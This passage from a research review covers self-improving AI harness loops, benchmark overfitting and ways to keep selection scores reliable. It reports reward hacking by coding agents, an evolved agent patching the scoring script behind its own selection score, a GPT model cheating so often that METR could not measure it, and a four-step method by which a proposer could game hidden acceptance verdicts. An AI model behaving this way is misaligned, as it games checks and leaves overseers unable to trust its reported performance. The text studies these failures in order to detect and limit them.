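The closest thing to a controlled experiment is *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own method of evolving harnesses with four earlier ones. Every search started from the same harness, used the same frozen model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had the same budget of candidates. In each of three fields, the search used a single benchmark, and the researchers then ran the finished harness unchanged on benchmarks the search had not used.

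RRSI lets the proposer edit any part of the harness but restrains the search in several ways:

- The number of separate edits in one candidate has a limit that falls over the run. If it starts at five and ends at one, it is three at the halfway point. Late changes are therefore small enough to credit or blame individually.
- A second model reads each proposed change before any testing and rejects it if it mentions particular tasks, names or answers. A leaking candidate never earns the high score that would make it tempting.
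- A candidate's score may not fall below the best score so far by more than the noise the researchers measured by testing the unchanged harness repeatedly. Because the floor hangs from the best score and not the latest one, a series of small losses cannot add up.
- A candidate may use more tokens only in proportion to its gain. With invented settings of 5% plus 2% per point, a 4-point gain could raise the cost by at most 13%.
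- The system reports parts of the harness that have recently produced no gain to the proposer as candidates for deletion.

Chen and colleagues highlight a version of RRSI without these restraints, which reached the highest score of any version on the tasks that guided the search, 92.8, but averaged only 40.3 on the outside benchmarks. The original harness also scored about 40 on the outside benchmarks, so the unrestrained search ended within a point of where it began. The 52-point gap between the two scores is not proxy drift, because they come from different benchmarks and the original harness had a similar outside score. The four earlier methods also kept little of their gains on the outside benchmarks, and several finished below the original harness.

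The restrained version gained on every outside benchmark. The table sets its gains beside those of the Mendel Gödel Machine.

| Loop and selection benchmark | Gain inside | Outside benchmark | Gain outside | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel, short programming tasks | 42.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| Mendel, short programming tasks | 42.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 13.3 | 0.31 |
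| RRSI, command-line tasks | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| RRSI, engineering design | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng | 4.3 | 0.9, on different scales |
| RRSI, legal work | 1.1 | 40 untouched tasks from the same benchmark | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| RRSI, legal work | 1.1 | Three benchmarks of other professional work | 3.5 to 4.7 | 3.2 to 4.3 |

(RRSI's abstract puts its largest outside gain at 4.3 points, while the main text gives 4.7.)

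The ratios above 1 deserve little weight. Noise could have considerably changed a gain of 1.1 points on 120 tasks, and dividing by such a small, noisy number makes the ratio unreliable. The other benchmarks may also have had more room for improvement. A low ratio can be just as misleading. The Mendel Gödel Machine kept a smaller share of its gain than RRSI did in most fields, but its outside gains were the largest in the table. It also began with a much weaker model, which may have left more for a better harness to fix.

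The meaning of a low ratio depends on which tasks the audit uses. If they are new tasks of the same kind, a low ratio points to luck or to tricks that suit particular tasks. If they come from another benchmark, the ratio also falls because the tasks require different skills, as when a loop trained on short exercises has to repair a bug in a large project. Xia and colleagues found that RRSI and the four earlier methods scored about the same on untouched tasks from the legal benchmark itself, and differed only on the other benchmarks. An audit on fresh legal tasks alone would have shown little benefit from the restraints. RecurSE, a loop in the census that improves model judges, had a related problem that its developers call "validation deception", in which accuracy rose on validation cases in a familiar style and fell on cases in other styles.

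### AIDE² and its gains on unfamiliar work

AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, is the strongest case on the other side. Its inner agent receives code and a public score to improve, and revises the code until it has spent a fixed sum on tokens and computing. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. An agent's grade is its average private score across tasks from three families: training models, solving optimisation puzzles, and improving other agents' harnesses. An outer agent sees the grades and rewrites the inner agent's code. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it earns a higher grade.

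This separation stops the inner agent from tuning its solutions directly to the grade. But the outer loop still selects on the grade, so the grade is not an independent check.

In the main eight-day run, the researchers graded the original agent and had the outer agent write 99 rewrites. They accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The hand-built agent from the earlier comparison of improvers scored 0.749. The number of successes alone doesn't show the sustained trend that the researchers infer from it. In the null loop from the section on luck, 99 useless proposals would produce seven or more accepted changes in about one run in nine, or slightly less often if some crash without a grade, as some did here. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

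The outside benchmarks are much better evidence because none of them influenced the choice of agents. The researchers tested the original agent, the incumbent from step 47 and the final agent from step 85.

| Outside benchmark | Type of work | Tasks and runs | Better evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation puzzles from programming contests | 10 tasks, 10 runs each | Step 85 |
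| MLE-Bench | Machine learning competitions | 22 tasks, 3 runs each | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Improving code from machine learning research | 18 tasks, 3 runs each | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Speed and accuracy of a weather model's core code | 1 task, 3 runs | Step 47 |

Both evolved agents beat the original on all four, and the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on each. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, though no task in the selection benchmark resembled it. In every run, both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods. The original and hand-built agents found comparable changes in one run at most.

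We can't calculate a transfer ratio for AIDE² because the four outside benchmarks use different units, such as contest performance, percentile rank and forecast skill. The extra rounds between steps 47 and 85 raised the selection score but lowered the outside score on two of the four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to a selection benchmark that averages over very different tasks. It could also be an early sign of proxy drift, but two saved versions are too few to tell.

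The final agent's code suggests that the gains transferred because the changes behind them don't depend on knowing the selection tasks. The original agent put its whole history into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent reads a short summary instead, which made its prompts typically 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. When money is the limit, shorter prompts allow more attempts at any task. The final agent also spreads its attempts over five broad strategies and returns to the best solution so far with a different strategy every five steps, whereas the original kept refining whichever solution scored highest. Other additions had no effect. For example, a rule meant to avoid picking a solution that had scored well by luck never changed which solution the agent chose.

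### Less reward hacking, and a patched scoring script

The developers of AIDE² also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a family of tasks that the loop had not used. Using the method from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, they checked whether a kernel's speed-up remained when it ran inside a complete training program. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the step-47 agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the hand-built agent.

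These percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so they correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is large enough to take seriously, but the same kernel can appear with more than one program, so the evidence is weaker than 38 separate tests would provide. The lead over the hand-built agent is only three cases. As in the earlier study, the measure also includes very small legitimate speed-ups, so the rate could have fallen partly because the agent found larger ones.

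Still, this loop did not increase hacking, though selecting on scores could easily have done so. One possible cause is a standing instruction in the final agent's prompts that solutions will be tested on private data and should generalise. The experiment does not show which rewrites were responsible.

The same agent is the one case of a compromised audit in Chen and colleagues' census. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent carries a small patch that stops this. The paper presents the patch as a repair, because the agent fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That seems right, but the patch also changed the code that produces the selection score. Preventing a crash can raise an agent's score without making the agent better at research, so part of the rise to 0.778 may have come from the patch. The patch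 is not an obvious threat to the transfer results, because it concerned a selection task and the four outside benchmarks had no part in selection.

All five authors work for Weco AI, the company that built the hand-made agent and uses it in production. To support using that agent as a yardstick, the paper reports that it ranks among the strongest on FML-Bench. The main results follow one lineage from one run.

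### What separated the loops that transferred

Hidden scores and varied tasks may have helped AIDE²'s gains hold up outside the loop, but RRSI gained on other tasks without either. It chose harnesses using scores on the same tasks that the proposer learned from, with a single benchmark in each field. A held-out test doesn't guarantee that gains will hold up, as the robot's case shows.

AIDE² and RRSI both limit spending and allow for luck. AIDE² sets a fixed budget for each task, and RRSI limits extra tokens. A loop that can't raise its score by using more compute has to look for better methods, which are more likely to help on other tasks. To allow for luck, AIDE² averages several runs of each task, and RRSI measures the noise before it starts and accounts for it when accepting changes.

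The clearest difference is that in the failures, the selection score measured something other than the job. The robot's tests rewarded separate steps, and A-Evolve-Training's leaderboard rewarded a ranking. In AIDE², by contrast, the agents were selected on research tasks and then audited on other research tasks.

This comparison is weak. It covers only a handful of loops, which differ in field, model, budget and starting point, and any of those differences could explain the outcomes. The loops are also conspicuous cases, not a random sample. Whether a loop counts as a success also depends on the test. AIDE² counts as one because it gained on every outside benchmark. The Mendel Gödel Machine did too, but the census lists it as a divergence because its outside gains were smaller than its inside ones. We can't tell whether AIDE² would pass that second test, because the gains are in different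 units.

The comparison within RRSI is stronger because the searches shared a model, a starting harness and a budget. It suggests that restraining a search can raise the gain outside the loop from almost nothing to about four points. But RRSI both designed the restraints and ran the competing methods, and the census records no audited repeats of its whole search. Repeats matter because two runs of one method can end with quite different harnesses. Only 20 of the 90 core studies audited two or more runs.

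## Has machine learning research as a whole overfitted its benchmarks?

Machine learning research works like a large, slow self-improvement loop. Researchers propose methods, score them on a shared benchmark, rank them on a leaderboard, and build their next papers on the winners. The test set often stays the same for years, so many researchers assumed that part of the reported progress was an illusion.

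Researchers who collected fresh test data found very little overfitting in image classification and prediction contests. Language model benchmarks have more serious problems, but the documented ones are mostly faulty tests, selective reporting, leaked answers and cheating rather than repeated use of one test set.

### The warning from theory

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests. Participants receive test items without the answers and submit predictions repeatedly. After each submission, they see their score on the public part of the answers. When the contest ends, Kaggle ranks them on the remaining, private part.

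A participant could exploit the public score much as the student in the section on luck did with 99 sheets of random guesses. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 4,000 public answers. A rough calculation suggests that after 1,000 random submissions the majority vote would score about 61% in public and 50% in private. In general, the gap between the two scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

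Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If the margin is one percentage point, the best score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. The replies therefore contain little information, and the proof applies an ordinary correction for multiple tests to every possible sequence of replies. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error from the attack by ten but raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only about a quarter. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of counting in REUSE, their acceptance rule for automated loops.

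*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test set is small.

Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on a real contest about predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams had made 1,785 valid submissions. The 50 leading submissions did slightly better on the private answers than on the public ones, so there was little overfitting for the Ladder to correct, and it changed only a few places in the top ten.

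### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues ran a more direct test. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. The team built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedures, then tested existing classifiers on them. For ImageNet, they took images from the same photo-sharing site and period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

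Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equalled about five years of progress. But the classifiers still ranked in almost the same order, as these five examples show.

| ImageNet classifier | Original test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (before neural networks took over) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
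| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Later classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones, measured in percentage points. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original test and 28.2 on the new one, a transfer ratio of 1.07. If researchers had been fitting the original test images, later classifiers should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

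This ratio slightly overstates how much of the progress carried over, because a harder test spreads strong classifiers further apart. Recht and colleagues sketch a model that accounts for this by giving each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill, both on the scale of a normal curve. The last column of the table converts the scores to that scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the drops are nearly constant but rise slightly, and about 94% of the gain since AlexNet carries over. The missing 6% could be due to mild overfitting or to greater variation in difficulty among the new images.

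Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. To see how much the choice of images matters, they made three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many workers had to agree that an image showed its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set with the least agreement, 3.2 points lower for the middle set and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most. They caution that reusing the original test might also have inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

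### A hundred and twenty contests

Two image collections are a small sample, so *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, private scores rose along with public ones. In the exception, the organisers had not split the data at random.

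The researchers then looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Two more contests stood out, one with a public test of only 90 items and the other with brain recordings from just seven people. Elsewhere, the gaps were typically below one percentage point. They were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to matter much. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variation.

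### Why the damage was small

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new method is well ahead of the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Recht and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the classifiers may have been too similar for much overfitting to occur. Reusing a test set leads to overfitting only if some available classifier does much better on it than it would in general, and standard training on a fixed set of images may produce few such classifiers. The neural networks tested on CIFAR-10 shared many of their mistakes, which fits this explanation, but Recht and colleagues say their data do not favour either explanation.

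Large test sets also helped limit overfitting. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 10,000 images is 0.4 points. Because of the winner's curse, the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good classifiers would look about 1.3 points better than it is, or less if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 tasks, the standard error of a single score could reach 12 points.

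### What stable rankings mean for a selection loop

A self-improvement loop uses scores to choose between candidates, so an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect the choice. ImageNet scores overstated how well classifiers would handle new photographs, but researchers could still use them to identify which methods to build on. The inflation matters more to someone deciding whether a system is good enough to use.

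However, the model rankings were stable across a very wide range of accuracy, from about 21% to 83%. They were less reliable at the top. PNASNet ranked first on the original test with 82.9%, and a similar network, NASNet-A, ranked fourth with 82.5%. On the new images, both scored 72.2%, with NASNet-A ranked first and PNASNet third. A self-improvement loop mostly compares systems this close in accuracy. The ImageNet result suggests that a long run of selection can move in the right direction even when many individual choices are little better than chance.

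### Leaked answers and chosen scores

Language models weakened some of these protections. A contest organiser keeps the answers secret, and each submission reveals only one number. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. One solution leaked through this contamination can do more damage than hundreds of scored submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, cited by Chen and colleagues, document leaks between training and test data in many fields that have adopted machine learning. Outsiders rarely know what a language model trained on, so it is hard to say how much of its score comes from leaked answers.

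Companies can also inflate scores by choosing which ones to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

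To measure how much luck could affect the scores, the team submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of 10 or 11. The best of 27 identical versions would therefore score about 20 points too high on average.

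Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer also finds a better one. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, so its size is uncertain.

Private testing also benefited companies by giving them more of the visitors' questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. To test the effect of this data, the team trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the share from 0 to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely tracks the Arena, but had little benefit on other tasks, so most of the improvement in this experiment was specific to the benchmark.

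Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they started investigating after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

### Coding tests that reject good answers and accept bad ones

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. Some tests turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

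In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it was giving up this version too. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

These were the hardest tasks for models, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500 were faulty, so an agent that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for improvement on sound tasks alone. An agent could beat 84% only by passing some of the faulty tests, for example because its solution happened to match what the tests checked for or because it had seen the original fix in training.

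OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

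Some of the faults make scores too low, such as tests that require details the instructions never mention, while others make them too high, such as tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

If 34% of the tasks are broken, as the engineers judged, an agent could score at most 66% by solving only sound tasks. The best agent scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests can explain up to about 9 of those percentage points. The remaining 5 or so presumably come from tasks with overly strict tests or unclear instructions, which the agent may have passed by following the project's conventions, guessing correctly or remembering the original solution.

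Several of the outside checks in the previous section used these two benchmarks. Tasks that no agent can pass lower the scores before and after a loop by the same proportion, so they shrink a measured gain without reversing it. Weak tests are more worrying, because a harness that learns to write plausible but incomplete fixes would score higher on them.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

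A passing test is also only a proxy for useful code. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, measures the difference in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

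The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this correction, the models still scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

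The models may be capable of better work than the study shows, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

For a self-improvement loop, it matters more whether the gap widens as scores rise (proxy drift). The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap narrowed. The study is strong evidence that a gap exists but only weak evidence that it is widening.

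METR also gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and they judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of those bugs. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because a test that would reject some correct solution may still seldom reject the correct solutions it is given. OpenAI looked for such tests among tasks that models usually failed, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected a particular agent's correct solution, in a small sample from three projects.

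### When cheating decides the measurement

Unlike an image classifier, which only labels photographs, a coding agent can run programs and sometimes find a way round the test. METR measures such agents by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

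Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. The estimate depended almost entirely on this choice:

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

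Counting cheating as failure is a useful measure of what the model accomplishes under the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for the exploit. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as an honest success and raises them. METR's post is not a fully independent account, because it drew on confidential information and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

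Recht's team could check ImageNet scores by collecting new photographs, but new tasks alone would not have solved METR's problem, because a model that looks for loopholes can look for them in new tasks too.

### Replacing worn-out benchmarks

When a benchmark stops being informative, researchers usually move to another. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 still ranked methods well when Recht's team checked them after almost a decade of use. SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred coding test from 2024 until February 2026. OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Pro for about five months.

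These lifetimes reflect two causes. A benchmark can stop being useful because models have learned to do what it tests, which is a success, or because it turns out to be faulty. SWE-bench Pro had its faults from the beginning, but they mattered more as scores rose, because broken tasks caused a growing share of the remaining failures. OpenAI notes that better models also make such faults easier to find, since its agents can now run the tests and inspect failed attempts in detail.

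Replacing a benchmark removes some kinds of proxy drift, because researchers have not yet fitted models to the new tasks and the models have had less chance to see the answers. But scores on the new benchmark can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified and its successor scores 60% on SWE-bench Pro, the successor may be much better or no better. Researchers can avoid this problem by running old models on the new test, as Recht's team did.

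A replacement benchmark can also have the same faults as the one it replaces. SWE-bench Pro again takes its tasks automatically from projects' histories. People wrote the tests in those histories to check one particular change, not to define what any correct change should do. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Its judgement is worth taking seriously because few others have examined the tasks so closely, but it also sells models that compete on these benchmarks.

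### How an automated loop differs from the field

A single run of Sun and colleagues' automated loops for classifying forest types could test up to 1,600 candidates from one small language model, roughly as many as the 200 teams submitted in the photo contest. The usual acceptance rules let through some useless changes, but these did little harm, since REUSE, which accepted none, ended within 0.04 points of the best of those rules.

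Those loops had large test sets and could change only two things at a time among the type of model, its settings, the input features and the data preparation. That limit fits Recht and colleagues' suggestion that a narrow range of candidates protects against overfitting. A loop that can write any program loses that protection. The SpecBench compiler that looked up stored answers is the kind of candidate that does far better on the test than in general, and ordinary training of image classifiers would never have produced one like it.

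The field is also slower to adopt a bad idea because it has many independent research groups. Each group decides whether to build on a method, and some will try it on their own data first. In an automated loop, the next version immediately inherits the winning proposal's code, and if the same model writes every proposal, its blind spots recur in all of them. However, laboratories use similar methods and train models on similar text, so the field is less diverse than you would expect from the number of laboratories.

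The field also has the advantage of outsiders who notice failures and have reasons to complain. Cohere's researchers investigated the Arena because their model was at a disadvantage, and the maintainers rejected code that would otherwise have become part of their projects. This correction is slow. OpenAI took more than a year to abandon SWE-bench Verified, whereas the main run of AIDE² produced 99 rewrites in eight days and had no users to report that a new version was worse.

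## What does it cost to keep a score reliable?

An automated loop has no rival laboratories or maintainers to point out that a new version is worse, so its operators have to arrange the checking themselves. They can use extra test tasks, use people's time, or require stronger evidence, which means turning down some real gains. Most remedies work against only one or two of the four Goodhart types.

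### Demanding stronger evidence

The acceptance rule that needs the least testing keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, but it is also the most likely to accept candidates that scored well by luck (regressional Goodhart). Sun and colleagues compared it with stricter rules in the forest-classification experiment from the section on luck. They ran each rule 30 times for 200 rounds, reusing the same 2,000 test examples in every round.

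| Acceptance rule | Useless changes among those accepted | Real gain in accuracy (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead, always editing the incumbent | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Any lead, editing one of the top four versions | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Significance test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Same test, with the 5% divided among 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
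| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

An ordinary significance test removed nearly all the useless changes without any extra computing. It lowered final accuracy by about 0.6 points here, but with 10,000 examples it caused no loss and gave the highest final accuracy. Dividing the 5% allowance among every possible comparison was so strict that the loop lost two thirds of its progress.

Making the test set five times larger without changing the rule helped less. The rule in the first row still accepted 71 useless changes, although the overstatement fell to 0.15 points. A larger test probably lets the loop accept smaller leads, and many small leads aren't real.

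REUSE accepted no useless changes at either size and finished within 0.04 points of the best rule. Its only feedback to the proposer is whether it accepted a candidate. It decides using the tasks where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If there are 40 of these and the candidate wins 30, a result that good would occur by luck alone about once in 900 tries.

REUSE then requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It allows a 5% risk of accepting any useless change in the whole run, and splits that risk among all the tests that could arise. After ten rounds with one candidate each, the proposer has received one of 1,024 possible sequences of verdicts. For any given sequence, the next candidate doesn't otherwise depend on the test set, so an ordinary test is valid. Splitting the risk across all the sequences keeps the total within 5%, whichever one occurs.

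The comparison slightly favors REUSE because it also screened its candidates on 20,000 development examples before submitting them. A variant that skipped this screening and tested one candidate every round accepted about one change per run instead of three. Screening on 20,000 examples is easy for a small classifier, but that many coding tasks would be 40 times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

### The price of a small gain

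Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest real gain that REUSE can reliably detect. Let n be the number of test tasks, d the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results, and δ the risk allotted to this comparison. The versions disagree on about dn tasks. If the candidate is no better, its wins minus its losses will typically miss zero by √(dn). Holding the risk to δ requires a lead of about √(2L) times that, where L = ln(2/δ). Dividing by n turns the lead into a share of tasks:

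smallest detectable gain = √(2dL/n).

If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks and δ is 0.0001, close to what REUSE would allot to a fourth submission after two acceptances, then L is 9.9. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 800 tasks, and a 1-point gain about 20,000. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Zhao and colleagues report that one SpecBench run on one task cost about $3 in API charges with Claude Code and about $50 with Codex. At those prices, testing a single candidate for a 1-point gain would cost roughly $64,000 to $1 million. Many loops use far fewer tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 60 in its shorter runs, where two versions that disagree on 10% of tasks would differ on six. A candidate that was no better would still have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six, so no change of that kind could pass.

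Frequent testing further increases the number of tasks needed. If the loop tests one candidate every round, then by round 200, after five acceptances, L has grown to about 40 and every gain needs four times as many tasks. The guarantee is also conservative. In ten further runs with 2,000 examples, REUSE could guarantee an average gain of only 0.74 points, while the gain on separate data was 6.38 points.

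The guarantee covers performance on tasks like those in the test set. A change that raises the score on all such tasks without serving the goal would pass every time. For example, longer explanations would pass if the grader favours length. REUSE protects against luck and repeated use of one test, but not against a badly chosen score.

### Hidden scores

Hiding scores helps against adversarial Goodhart as well as luck, because a proposer has difficulty aiming at a score it cannot see. But hiding them also removes feedback, which the operators have to replace with other tasks that the proposer may study. Someone also has to write the hidden tests. SpecBench has about 90 hidden tests per task and nearly 60 visible ones, and its designers needed a reference program for each task to confirm that a correct solution could pass them all.

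Grades are often only partly hidden. AIDE² keeps the private grade from the agent being improved, but the outer agent that rewrites it sees all the earlier grades. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a reviewer inside this outer agent that reads the evaluation's output files over several steps. This access may be how the loop came to patch a faulty scoring script, and it could also have led to an exploit.

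Even bare verdicts leak information. Sun and colleagues prove this with a simplified model in which a proposer learns about the test set from acceptances alone:

1. The proposer takes a feature that makes no difference to true performance. By chance, it will slightly help or hurt on these particular test tasks.
2. It combines the feature with a small genuine improvement, sized so that the pair passes only if the feature happens to help on this test.
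3. Each acceptance identifies one lucky feature. The accepted changes are all real improvements, so nothing looks wrong.
4. After 20 acceptances, say, it submits a version that gives more weight to all 20 lucky features and contains no new improvement. Their luck adds up, and the test accepts a useless change.

To block this, the standard of evidence has to rise with the number of acceptances, at roughly the rate REUSE uses. The model assumes graded scores and a proposer that deliberately tries to do this, so it doesn't show that an ordinary loop with pass/fail tests would leak as much.

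Secrecy and randomness cannot provide a complete guarantee either. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time. A computer could turn it into a fixed gate that is always right by working through every possible sequence of flips and taking the majority answer. Their main theorem rules out such a fixed gate, so the random one is impossible too. They argue that hidden gates face the same limit. The theorem applies to gates that must handle every possible program with no time limit, so random spot checks can still catch ordinary faults.

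### Fresh tasks and repeated scoring

If every round used new tasks, earlier verdicts would give no information about the next test. In a 200-round loop with one candidate per round, splitting the 5% risk evenly would allow 0.00025 per round. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point gain would then take about 720 new tasks each round, or 144,000 in total. Under REUSE, about 3,200 reused tasks would still be enough to detect that gain at round 200 after five acceptances.

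Fresh tasks are therefore a costly fix when luck is the only problem. They are worth more when the old tasks are no longer secret, because no version of the system has been able to memorise the new ones. Sun and colleagues suggest refreshing the test set periodically as an extension of their method, but have not tested it.

Scoring the current version again is much cheaper, and it guards against one lucky score misleading the rest of a search, a danger that *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* raises. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites in its main run, so scoring each newly accepted version a second time would have added about 7% to the evaluation cost. A second run on the same tasks corrects for luck in how the agent behaved, but not in which tasks it faced.

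Moser and colleagues recommend tests with a longer time limit. Running these occasionally addresses one form of extremal Goodhart, in which a version does well only under the usual limit. A test with triple the time limit uses at most three times as much compute as a normal one, so running it every tenth round adds at most 30% to the compute used for testing. Choosing the rounds at random would make it harder for an agent to prepare for the longer tests.

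Wide audits take more runs. Testing one AIDE² agent on its four outside benchmarks took 223 runs. The comparison of improvers produced six final agents, so auditing them all this way would have taken more than 1,300 runs.

### Limits on complexity

Xia and colleagues built two groups of restraints into RRSI. Those on proposals include the limit on edits, a record of failed ideas, and a push towards untouched parts of the harness when progress stalls. Those on acceptance include the noise allowance, the limit on extra tokens and the screening for leaked answers. Xia and colleagues also ran the search with each group removed.

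| Version | Score on selection tasks | Average on outside benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Restraints on proposals only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Restraints on acceptance only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Both | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Each group alone recovered part of the outside gain, and both together did best. The restraints lowered the selection score by 2.3 points, so an operator watching only that score would think the search was worse. The restraints also saved money by cutting token use from 2.4 times the original harness's to about 1.6 times.

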